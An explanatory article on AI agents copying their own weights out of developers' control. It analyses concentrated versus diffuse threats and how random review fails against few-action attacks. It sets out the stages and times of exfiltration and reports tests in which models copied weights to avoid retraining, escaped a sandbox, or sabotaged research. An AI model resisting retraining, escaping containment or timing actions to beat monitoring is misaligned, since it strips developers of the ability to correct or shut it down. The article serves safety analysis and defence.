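# AI agents copying their own weights: a threat that needs few actions, and what it demands of monitoring

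## What it means for an AI to copy its own weights

Self-exfiltration is when an AI system copies its own weights, without permission, to computers outside its developer's control. "Exfiltration" is the security term for smuggling data out of a network. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

Developers worry about an AI copying its own weights because they can't watch, retrain or switch off a copy that runs on someone else's machines, as they can with a model on their own. The copying may also take very few steps, in which case it would be finished before a reviewer opened the logs the next morning.

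### The file

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into more text. Training sets the numbers in that calculation, called weights, by trial and correction over an enormous amount of data, and they stay fixed afterwards. The weights contain everything the developer paid for in training. In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who gets the file of weights avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only two other things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. This is a far smaller piece of information, small enough for an engineer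 to remember, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

Running a model is also much easier than training one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI. The finished model runs on a cluster of only a few GPUs.

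The size of the file is the number of weights times the space each one takes up. A trillion weights at one byte each come to one terabyte (TB), which fits on a portable hard drive. Barnett puts the top open models, whose developers let anybody download the weights, at around 1 TB. The companies with the strongest closed models generally don't disclose their models' sizes, so this figure is only a guide to the order of magnitude. A terabyte is still rather a lot of data to send unnoticed. RAND saw the large size of frontier models as a help to the defender, because it makes copying easier to spot or prevent. Egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, also rely on the models being large.

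A copy of the weights file is nearly all that is needed to run the agent, but the file does nothing on its own. A person or program has to load it onto machines with enough memory and connect it to software that turns the model's output into actions.

### Where an agent's commands run

That software turns a model into an agent, meaning a model run in a loop with tools so that its outputs become actions on computers. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates three jobs that almost always sit on different computers. The inference server holds the weights and computes the model's outputs. The scaffold is a program, usually on its own server, that keeps the loop going. The execution environment is the machine that runs the agent's commands, often an isolated sandbox.

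When someone asks an agent to repair broken software, for example, the scaffold combines the request with its standing instructions and sends the text to the inference server. The inference server runs the text through the weights and sends back more text in a format the scaffold can parse, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold passes the command to the execution environment, which runs it and returns the result. The scaffold adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the inference server for the next step. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or stuck.

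Only one of those steps uses the weights, and its output is text. The agent can't necessarily open the weights file just because a computer somewhere is using it to generate that text. The agent's commands run on another machine, with whatever files and network connections the operators have put there. The Redwood post gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, working as an agent on the author's laptop. The weights are in Anthropic's data centre, which the laptop can't access, so the agent would have to break in from outside, with no advantage over any other hacker.

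Careless set-ups don't keep all of these parts separate. The same author keeps both the scaffold and the execution environment on the laptop. The company Sakana AI also kept the two together for its "AI scientist", a system that writes and runs its own experiments, and the system edited its own code to extend its time limit. An agent in such a set-up can tamper with its own loop, but this doesn't help it reach the weights.

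An agent doing research inside an AI developer may need to retrain a model or examine its internals, which it can't do through a text connection. Redwood Research expects that some research will probably require weights in the agent's execution environment. For agents that only need to query a model, its post recommends a shared inference service, partly because pooling requests is more efficient and partly because the developer can add any monitoring it wants to a server the agent does not control. If the weights are on the agent's own machine, that safeguard is gone, and the simplest form of self-exfiltration is to send the file to an outside address. The post's author doubts that even this would go smoothly, since the agent would need enough outgoing bandwidth and a computer to receive the copy.

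Developers also have more than one weights file to guard. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads many instances of the weights across different chips and saves numerous checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at successive stages. An agent that launches and repairs training runs may work on the systems that store these copies. An agent that writes code for the company's infrastructure may never need to access a weights file directly, if its code later runs on a server that can.

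### What counts and what does not

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes self-exfiltration as one route to serious harm. The model copies its weights to an outside server, sets up scaffolding there, and then pays for or steals enough computing power to keep itself running. Here, self-exfiltration means only the copying, which is complete once the file is on the outside machine. Whether the copy can then sustain itself is a separate question. The distinction matters because a copy that never runs itself can still do damage. Anthropic notes that criminals could steal the weights from wherever they land, which may well have worse security than the developer.

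The same description covers an agent that copies another model's weights. This is not strictly self-copying, but the developer still loses control of a model, and the defences are largely the same.

Theft by people also puts the weights on an outsider's machine, but a person takes the file rather than the model itself. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, pointing to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate, hypothetical theft, in which attackers who have already broken into an inference server smuggle the weights out in pieces, hidden inside the model's answers to fake user accounts.

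Escape from a sandbox is the event most easily confused with self-exfiltration, because news reports describe both as an AI "getting out". The system card that accompanied Anthropic's Mythos Preview describes one such escape. A simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured test computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access from a system with permission to reach only a few services. The researcher learned of this from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. But the weights were on a separate system, and the model showed no ability to reach them. Only its commands and their effects got outside the test computer. The same distinction applies to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of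 a test environment, because a breakout alone does not put the weights on anyone else's computer.

In a rogue internal deployment, the AI stays on its developer's own computers and runs there without authorisation or oversight. An agent might write its own loop in the execution environment and run it on the chips there, or secretly connect a scaffold it built to the company's inference server. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It judged that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. A developer that discovers a rogue deployment can still shut it down because it owns the machines, but discovering it is harder. In its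 risk report, Anthropic mentions that many employees might notice chips being used for work nobody requested, but rates this as only a weak safeguard.

An agent could also take a hybrid approach, moving only its scaffold to a rented server and continuing to query the developer's inference server with stolen credentials. From outside, this would look very much like an AI that had escaped, but the weights would still be in the data centre, and cancelling the credentials would stop the agent.

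Imitation, finally, needs no access to the file. Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers and train a second model on them, as a start-up would if it built a cheap chatbot from a million of Claude's replies. Brown and colleagues observe that such models typically perform significantly worse than the original. They also cite work that slightly blurs the line between imitating and stealing, in which researchers recovered the exact weights of a very simple classifier through its public interface, and others recovered the exact final layer of a much larger model. Nobody in their survey of earlier work recovered a whole language model this way, whereas self-exfiltration copies the original model in full.

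### Where the worry came from

In September 2023 Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of alignment research at OpenAI, published an essay titled "Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability" in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He wanted developers to measure whether their models could steal their own weights. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*, a forum post that reproduces much of the essay, includes his rule of thumb for whether a developer controls a model: "is the model running on your servers". If the model is running on someone else's servers, the developer can contact whoever runs them but may not get a reply.

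Leike distinguished a model's ability to copy itself out from its inclination to do so. Whether a model with that ability used it would depend on its alignment, meaning roughly whether it does what its developer intends, or on whether some person told it to. Both cases count as self-exfiltration because the developer did not permit the copying.

His forecast for the aftermath was fairly restrained. He thought an escaped model would probably fall behind newer ones because it lacked chips and world-class skill in machine learning, and might settle into some niche that paid its cloud bills, quite possibly a criminal one. He also saw an awkward side effect of good security, which is that a model has to be more capable to get past better defences and could then do more harm. The restrained forecast has held up less well, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) already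 includes AI research among the possible uses of a stolen internal model, along with large-scale misuse free of the developer's safeguards.

RAND's study came the following year and examined how the same file could be stolen. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined five levels of security to defend against them. The attackers they considered were all human, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations.

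The two lines of thought have since merged. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats weight exfiltration as something that either a rogue human or a rogue AI might do from inside a developer, and puts outside hackers and foreign states in a separate class. This grouping seems right, because an agent with company credentials and a job to do starts out much more like an employee than an outside intruder.

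Evidence on Leike's two questions, whether models can copy their own weights and whether they would, has come mostly from staged tests. In December 2024, Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* quoted the result of one such test on OpenAI's model o1. Testers planted memos, supposedly from o1's developers, that described it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy its supposed weights and overwrite the new model. The weights were fake, so the result is evidence of inclination under heavy prompting rather than ability. On ability, Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, got AI models to copy themselves onto other machines with no human help. Some outside experts replied that the test environments were much less secure than real networks. That is a fair objection to any claim that the models could do this to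 a well-defended company, but the models did copy themselves in the tests.

In Anthropic's own tests, an early version of Mythos Preview refused to help steal weights even under pressure, which suggests it was not inclined to do so. Anthropic does not treat that result as conclusive in its risk report. It thinks a real attempt would most likely come from a model that hits an obstacle partway through a long, difficult task and would find a copy of itself running elsewhere useful for getting around it, rather than from a secret wish for freedom.

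## Concentrated and diffuse threats

An agent that copies its weights to get around an obstacle has to succeed only once. An agent that held back a research programme by deliberately writing slightly worse code would have to keep doing so for months. A developer that reads a small sample of its agents' work will probably notice the bad code eventually, but will almost certainly miss the copying.

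A concentrated threat can cause irreversible harm in so few actions, or so little time, that reviewing the actions afterward is too late. A diffuse threat causes serious harm only through many bad actions over a long period, so reviewing a sample of actions can reveal the threat in time.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar distinction in a post called *Low-stakes alignment*. He defines a situation as low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number ...". Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. If a model in that situation starts writing poor summaries of meetings, the developer can collect the poor ones and retrain the model, and the summaries written in the meantime do little harm.

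Christiano also stated the idea mathematically. Suppose an AI makes T decisions one after another. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the future, if the AI behaves well from then on. Let k be the latency, which is roughly the number of decisions the AI makes before the developer can train it on the results of a given one. The goal is to keep the AI's total loss, relative to an AI that is aligned throughout, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves, and it becomes negligible over a long enough run.

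The product ρk is the damage an AI can do before retraining corrects it. In the high-stakes case, that damage is about as large as everything at stake, so the limit is useless because the harm is complete before there is a long run to average over. Even for low stakes, Christiano can derive the limit only for convex training problems, a simple class, and argues more loosely that neural networks should behave similarly.

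He wanted the distinction so that researchers could work on one half of alignment at a time. When the stakes are low, a developer can train on decisions as they come up and doesn't have to foresee the tricky ones, which leaves the problem of choosing a good training objective. He argued that low-stakes situations could still be dangerous, because even in a world where every big change took thousands of small steps, AI could cause a huge amount of trouble if people couldn't understand the steps.

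Christiano said he could define the low-stakes half but didn't quite know how to formulate the catastrophes. The word "concentrated" comes from later work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their safeguards. A natural way to start is to have people carefully review a random sample of the AI's actions. This can fail in two ways. In an auditing failure, the reviewers look at a bad action and don't recognise that it's bad. In a concentrated failure, the AI causes an irreversible catastrophe in so few actions, or so quickly, that the reviewers never get a chance to look.

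How concentrated a threat is therefore depends partly on who is reviewing and how fast. A theft that takes six hours is concentrated for a team that reads the logs every morning, but much less so for a team whose automated monitor responds within a minute. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* accordingly describes a spectrum. It places violations of a company's internal security rules, such as copying the weights or running agents without monitoring, mostly towards the concentrated end, and most other threats towards the diffuse end.

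### Count, time and plainness

The word "concentrated" tends to combine three properties: how many actions the harm needs, how long it takes to become irreversible, and how clearly each action shows bad intent. These don't always occur together. A harm that needs a thousand actions could take only a minute if a thousand agents work at once. A single line of code with a security hole may sit unused for a year, and a reviewer could take it for either an attack or an ordinary mistake.

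Nuclear inspectors already treat these properties separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It calls a diversion abrupt if a state takes a significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium, in a single action, and protracted if the state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. It separately estimates that converting plutonium metal into weapon components takes seven to ten days, but that plutonium still inside irradiated fuel takes one to three months. Two equally abrupt diversions can therefore leave inspectors very different amounts of time, and the agency plans how often to inspect based on the time available. Its glossary also has a separate entry for concealment, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. The parallel is limited because copying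 a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect the copying by measuring what is missing, as they can with plutonium.

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), considers similar properties. For each route to harm, it indicates roughly how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the misbehaviour would be. It also singles out routes that involve unrecoverable actions, for which it calls monitoring after the fact "an unsuitable mitigation".

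### What a random sample can catch

Suppose reviewers check 1% of an agent's actions, chosen at random, and recognise 90% of the bad ones they see. Their chance of catching any particular bad action is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so their chance of missing it is 0.991. If the harm requires n bad actions, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.991ⁿ.

| Bad actions the harm needs | Chance of catching at least one |
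|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 59.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% |

Reviewers can improve their chance of catching a bad action by reading more, but they would have to read about 70% of everything the agent did to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of three bad actions. Because they would be reading after the agent had acted, they might not prevent any of the harm they discovered.

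The formula assumes that each bad action has the same, independent chance of being sampled and recognised. But a reviewer who misses a certain kind of bug once will probably miss it again. This matters a great deal for diffuse threats but hardly at all for concentrated ones. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance that reviewers can always recognise a particular trick and a 10% chance that they never can. For a diffuse threat that needs 1,000 bad actions, the chance of missing all of them then rises from about one in 8,400 to one in ten. For a concentrated threat that needs three, the chance of catching at least one is about 2.7% either way.

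The sampling may not be independent either. If reviewers choose 1% of an agent's sessions and read each in full, a thousand bad actions in a single session amount to one draw, and the chance of catching any of them drops to about 1%.

Whether catching a bad action helps depends on when it happens, which the formula leaves out. At 0.9% per action, the first bad action that reviewers catch is, on average, about the 111th. If the thousand actions are spread evenly over a year, that catch comes about 40 days in, before most of the harm is done. If a thousand agents each take one bad action in the same minute, reviewers are just as likely to catch one, but only after all thousand have run.

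The 90% recognition rate assumes that the bad actions are plainly bad. If they look so much like honest mistakes that reviewers recognise only 1% of the ones they see, and reviewers see a random 1% of all actions, the chance of catching at least one of a thousand bad actions falls to 9.5%. This is only slightly higher than the chance of catching at least one of ten plainly bad actions.

Anthropic makes its own independence assumption about how often a model would attack. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and takes each with the same probability p, regardless of the rest. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p is 1/n, but even then it is only about 37% for large n. The other 63% of the time, the model never attacks or attacks at least twice. Anthropic takes this to support its view that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance.

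More than half of the 63% is the chance that the model never attacks, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. When the model does attack, it attacks exactly once about 58% of the time. A model that attacked more freely would reveal itself more often, and Anthropic doubts that any model would choose its odds of attacking so well. But Anthropic rightly claims the benefit only for threats it can recover from, because if a single success does permanent harm, a second attempt gives useful warning only when the first one failed.

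The attacks might not be independent. Anthropic notes that a human adversary who tampered with a model's training data could have planted instructions about which actions to take and how to coordinate them. In April, it thought this very unlikely and was moderately confident that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the routes to harm in its report. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

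### Three cases and a harder one

| Threat | Actions needed | Time before the harm is irreversible | How plain each action is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | Few | Until the file arrives outside | Plain |
| Slow sabotage of research | Many | Months | Hard to tell from a mistake |
| One poisoned batch of training data | One | Weeks or more | Depends on the data |
| Rogue internal deployment | Few to launch, many to do major damage | Unknown | Plain at the launch, hidden afterwards |

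Self-exfiltration is a concentrated threat. It may take only a few actions, and the developer has to respond before the transfer ends because it can't delete a file from a machine it doesn't control. Anthropic expects the start of an attempt to involve "a number of highly-suspicious actions". It thinks a model that copied its weights recklessly, to get past an obstacle, probably wouldn't try to hide what it was doing. A security measure might also stop a first attempt, and Anthropic expects that its monitoring would then detect the failure in time for it to add protections. A reviewer who saw the actions would have little trouble recognising them, but it is difficult to get anyone to look before the transfer ends.

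Unlike copying weights, slow sabotage takes many actions to do serious harm. Anthropic describes a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research. It might write buggy code, report fake data, pursue unpromising ideas or give wrong answers to small questions. Each of these is simple, but the model would have to do them very often while keeping its safety work from looking noticeably worse than its other work, since a gap would prompt an investigation. Anthropic therefore expects the damage and the chance of detection to rise together. For projects that are some employee's main priority, it thinks this kind of sabotage would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a given experiment or safeguard correctly. A fourfold delay could still do a lot of damage if it affected many projects at once and nobody noticed.

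This threat is as diffuse as possible in both the number of actions and the time they span. But the definition also requires that a sample can reveal the harm, which depends on reviewers recognising what they read. Anthropic rates its after-the-fact monitoring as good at recognising most kinds of misbehaviour by a coding agent in a single transcript, except strategic underperformance. The recognition rate here may be closer to 1% than 90%. This is Christiano's worry about harm in thousands of small steps, and it means that a diffuse threat can still be hard to catch. Some developers also can't read a sample at all, for instance because they have promised their customers strict privacy.

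A model could also sabotage work more selectively, by tampering with a few important experiments so that their results came out backwards. Anthropic thinks such actions would look fairly clearly misaligned to anyone who saw them, but might be rare enough for everyone to overlook. It expects that it could reverse most of the harm if it caught the tampering reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough, because its staff would then search for the rest. Redwood Research proposes closer review of work where a handful of bad actions could do serious damage, which is feasible because such work is rare and fairly easy to identify. Developers can't use the same approach against weight copying, because an agent could violate a security rule during quite routine work.

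The example of the poisoned batch comes from a reader's objection to the Redwood Research post. The reader pointed out that the developer doesn't always have to stop a catastrophic action immediately. An agent might produce a batch of data that would make the next generation of models misaligned, but the developer would have plenty of time to catch it before training began.

The poisoned batch is not a concentrated threat, provided that somebody checks every batch just before training. The objection is a good one, because the threat involves very few actions, and a 1% sample of actions would catch the batch less than 1% of the time. But nothing irreversible happens until the developer trains a model on the data, perhaps weeks later, so a check just before training would come early enough. Even after training, the developer can discard the model before anyone uses it.

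The extra time helps only if the developer can detect the poisoned data. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff spot-check the data by hand. It rates these safeguards as weak, partly because an agent could tamper with a small fraction of a dataset after the filters had run. It also doubts that one batch of poisoned data would be enough. It thinks a model would need more than it could produce in a single transcript, and would have to make each example subtle enough to avoid leaving clear evidence of tampering. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research takes data poisoning more seriously in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). He doesn't know of a compelling argument that an AI could cause a catastrophe in a few actions, but calls the data poisoning argument the strongest he has heard. Delay also helps the developer because data poisoned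 today has to get past whatever methods of inspecting data and models are in use by the time of training.

### Rogue internal deployment

The hardest case to classify is an AI that runs without authorisation on its developer's own computers. Shlegeris calls any deployment without the developer's safety measures a rogue deployment, whether it runs inside or outside the data centre. In his account, launching one is easy, but using it to cause a catastrophe is hard. An agent that works in an ordinary coding notebook with access to the weights might manage the launch in twenty lines of simple Python, but an AI that isn't wildly superhuman would need a large number of actions to amass money, weapons or influence on a global scale.

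Reviewers would normally have more chances to catch an agent that takes many bad actions. After the launch, however, the agent's actions no longer pass through the system that the reviewers sample. The share they check falls from 1% to zero, so they are no more likely to catch the agent if it takes a thousand bad actions than if it takes three. The same happens when a stolen copy runs on an outside server. In both cases a concentrated threat leads to a diffuse one that the developer no longer monitors, so the best time to use the monitoring is before or during the few actions that switch it off.

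The initial deployment can be very small. Shlegeris imagines one that runs on ten GPUs for an hour, which would still let the AI take thousands of unmonitored actions to look for a more lasting foothold.

An internal rogue deployment is easier to end because the developer owns the machines. Shlegeris points out that the developer could shut down the whole data centre, or destroy it if necessary, which would be expensive but reliable. Staying hidden for long is also hard. Anthropic notes that such a deployment would have to get past future safeguards as well as current ones, and doubts that Mythos Preview could act coherently and covertly for months. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after its assessment in early 2026, so the developer's advantage may be shrinking.

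Redwood Research nevertheless considers rogue internal deployments worse, because the AI would have more to work with. *Prioritizing threats for AI control* ranks preventing them first, getting useful, unsabotaged work out of AI systems second, and preventing other security failures, including self-exfiltration, third. Like Leike, the post predicts that an escaped copy would fall behind for lack of chips. The copy would also have no privileged access to the company. An AI that secretly used a quarter of the company's chips and could tamper with any job on them would have "de facto control over the core operations of the AI company". It could, for example, sabotage the research meant to make later models safe.

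This is the most severe version, and the Redwood Research post acknowledges that its feasibility is unclear. The post describes it as most plausible once AIs do most AI research on their own, because people would then know much less about what the chips were doing. The ranking also depends on politics. An escaped copy could make it unworkable for companies or governments to pause AI development, so the post says self-exfiltration might move up to second place if a pause of more than five years seemed likely.

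The two views are compatible. Shlegeris's point about shutdown concerns what a developer can do once it knows about the deployment, while Redwood Research's ranking depends on how much damage an AI could do before then. The developer's ability to switch off the machines doesn't help until somebody has a reason to use it. The time available runs from the launch until the AI does something that a shutdown can't undo, and it is hard to state because nobody outside the deployment knows how long that will be.

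The launch is therefore a concentrated threat for transcript review, because the relevant transcripts end at the launch. It is less concentrated for a developer that also monitors chip and network use, because that evidence keeps accumulating. Anthropic thinks it somewhat likely that its monitoring would catch at least one attempted rogue deployment before an AI used one to pursue another route to harm. The main exceptions it names are attacks that do great damage quickly, such as tampering with the monitoring itself or copying the weights to an outside server.

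## How many actions the copying takes

An agent that can already open the weights file and connect to an outside computer needs about one command to start copying the weights out. Most agents can't do either. In its April risk report, Anthropic wrote that leaking weights undetected would "take considerable planning and knowledge of our systems". How many actions the copying takes therefore depends on where the agent starts and what its job already lets it do.

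### Five stages

An agent in an ordinary sandbox would have to get through five stages: reach the system that stores the weights, gain permission to read them, find a path out of the company's network, move the data, and have somewhere to run the copy.

Reaching the weights usually takes many actions, because the agent's commands run on a different machine from the one that holds them. The agent would have to break out of its sandbox and then move across the internal network, probably with some failures that leave traces in the logs. Anthropic divides its network into isolated zones, so that breaking into one doesn't open the rest, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. The sandbox is a weaker barrier. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it sometimes misconfigured its sandboxes, and it judged Mythos Preview only "somewhat likely" to fail to break out.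 It described the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as stronger at cybersecurity tasks overall than any model it had released before.

Once the agent reached the storage system, it would still need permission to open the file. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights, according to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but in May he wasn't sure whether it had taken effect, and he knew of no such rule at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Requesting access takes one action, but it alerts someone who can refuse. An agent that stole credentials at Anthropic instead would have to use them quickly and from an approved network, because the company makes privileged accounts log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from elsewhere.

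The path out has to start from a machine that can read the weights. When Mythos Preview escaped from its test computer, it gained internet access for that computer, which is of little use for copying weights stored elsewhere. Anthropic's cloud settings also prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. Finding a way out takes no actions if the machine with the weights can connect freely to the internet, but otherwise it may take as long as reaching the weights did.

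Moving the data takes one command and some waiting.

The last stage has two parts, receiving the file and running the copy. Before the transfer starts, the agent needs a computer to receive the file. That computer only needs enough disk space, and setting it up may take a handful of actions. Running the copy needs expensive chips, and keeping it running needs a steady supply of money or stolen computing power. Anthropic thought that sustaining such an operation without detection was near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities.

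| Stage | Actions from an ordinary sandbox | Actions if the agent's job grants access |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Many | None |
| Reading them | One request that others must approve, or a further break-in | None |
| Finding a path out | None to many, depending on the network | None, if the job includes sending files outside |
| Moving the data | One | One |
| Receiving the copy | A few | A few |
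| Keeping the copy running | Many | Many |

An agent that starts with readable weights and an open connection could steal the weights in as few as two actions, one to set up a place for the file and one to send it. Few agents have both, but those in the research and training jobs described earlier come close. If an agent routinely copies checkpoints between data centres and can also connect to outside addresses, the harmful command might differ from a routine one only in its destination.

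Agents also get permissions that nobody chose for them individually. Wiblin points out that people at tech companies commonly run agents in a mode that skips requests for approval. An agent that a research scientist starts in this mode can do more or less whatever the scientist can. Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access". *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August report, lists among the company's disclosures an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Neither statement means that an agent could open a weights file, but some agents evidently start much closer to the weights than an agent in a locked sandbox does.

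### How long the transfer takes

The time for an unrestricted transfer is the file size divided by the connection speed. A terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, and 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. These are minimum times, because other traffic shares the line and the slowest link between the two computers sets the rate, so a data centre with fast lines can't send a file faster than a cheap rented server can receive it.

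The transfer takes the fewest actions of any stage, but it may take longer than anything else the agent does. A security team with somebody on call could plausibly respond to an alert within 2.2 hours, but 13 minutes is barely enough to read the alert and find out which machine it concerns. Shutting down the agent might not stop the transfer, because a computer can keep running a command after the agent that issued it has stopped. Somebody would have to stop the transfer itself or cut the connection.

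### What agents can do when told to

The fullest public test of the later stages is the Palisade Research study mentioned earlier, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a second computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy running. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, most of them with open models from the Qwen family, which copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model instead, because they run on their developers' servers and the researchers had no access to their weights.

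The testers completed the first three stages for the agent. It began on a machine that already held the weights in readable form and had an open connection to the target, and the software around the agent approved every command automatically. The agent had to break into the destination. Inside an AI company it would face roughly the reverse problem, because the weights are behind the strongest defences and the destination can be any server the agent is able to rent.

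Air and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. For self-exfiltration, the more relevant milestone is the arrival of the weights on the other machine. The paper also reports results for individual milestones, so the two measures can be compared.

| Model | Weights reached the target | Copy answered requests |
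|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 got the weights onto the second machine in 32 of 37 runs, but its success rate for self-replication was only 16%, mostly because it failed to set up the software afterwards. If the weights had been secret, their developer would have lost them in nearly all of those 32 runs. Agents sometimes downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, and Opus 4.6 did this most often. An agent can't do that with a closed model, so the figures in the middle column are probably somewhat too high as a measure of copying.

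The weights in the Claude tests took up about 119 GB, which would take about 16 minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second. In most of the experiments, the two "computers" were isolated compartments on a single server, so the copying didn't have to cross a real network. In one demonstration that did cross a real network, Air and colleagues gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy breaking into the next machine. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without any human help.

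The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness and none of the layers of defence a company would normally add. A successful attack revealed login details that real websites rarely keep in such a place, and the prompt gave the agent the target's address. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the danger was probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen credentials, but saw the study as a warning about where those threats are heading.

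Earlier tests required even less of the model. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target and didn't have to break in. They also describe RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, setting up the copy and keeping it running. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. RepliBench never required a model to do all of these steps in one run, so a high score on the separate parts was weak evidence that it could combine them. The Palisade study did require several steps in one run, and the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months suggests that models have become much better at combining them.

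Finding somewhere to run the copy remains difficult. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that have suitable chips and are easy to break into. Chips can also be rented. Air and colleagues' 119 GB model needed two high-end chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. A 1 TB model would need at least thirteen such chips just to hold the weights, which would cost roughly $800 to $1,250 a day at the same prices. Wiblin mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. If an escaped 1 TB model started with the same sum and also earned nothing, it would run out of money within a week unless it stole its computing power.

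Smaller models need much less hardware. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether small AI models could spread across poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Models with under 30 billion weights could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The larger open model GLM-5.2 completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* describes how the researchers also got 15 cheap TV boxes to run a relatively large model together, though slowly. Anthropic forecast that models small enough for such devices could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. These results have little direct bearing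 on a secret 1 TB model, which would be far harder to spread this way, but they do suggest that a lack of proper servers is a weaker obstacle than it used to be.

### Whether agents try

The Palisade agents copied weights because they were told to. Other tests have measured how often agents do it on their own initiative, and the rate depends heavily on what the testers tell them. In the December 2024 test described earlier, o1 tried to copy what it took to be its weights in 2% of cases. Air and colleagues cite a much higher rate for Claude 3 Opus, which copied its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In the control condition, it did so in 0.5% of trials.

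Anthropic reported similar behaviour in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In a few cases the model took fictional opportunities to send its weights to an outside server, generally when it had reason to think somebody was about to retrain it for clearly harmful purposes. It was more willing to continue a copying attempt that already appeared to be under way than to start one. In all these tests the researchers supplied the motive and the access.

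A more worrying result comes from another study that Air and colleagues cite, which used a scenario closer to ordinary work. Researchers gave models access to a system for managing a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. Over half of the models tried to replicate themselves. Copying a program to more machines is a normal way to handle a heavy workload, so the models may just have been overdoing their task. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although success rates in its capability tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

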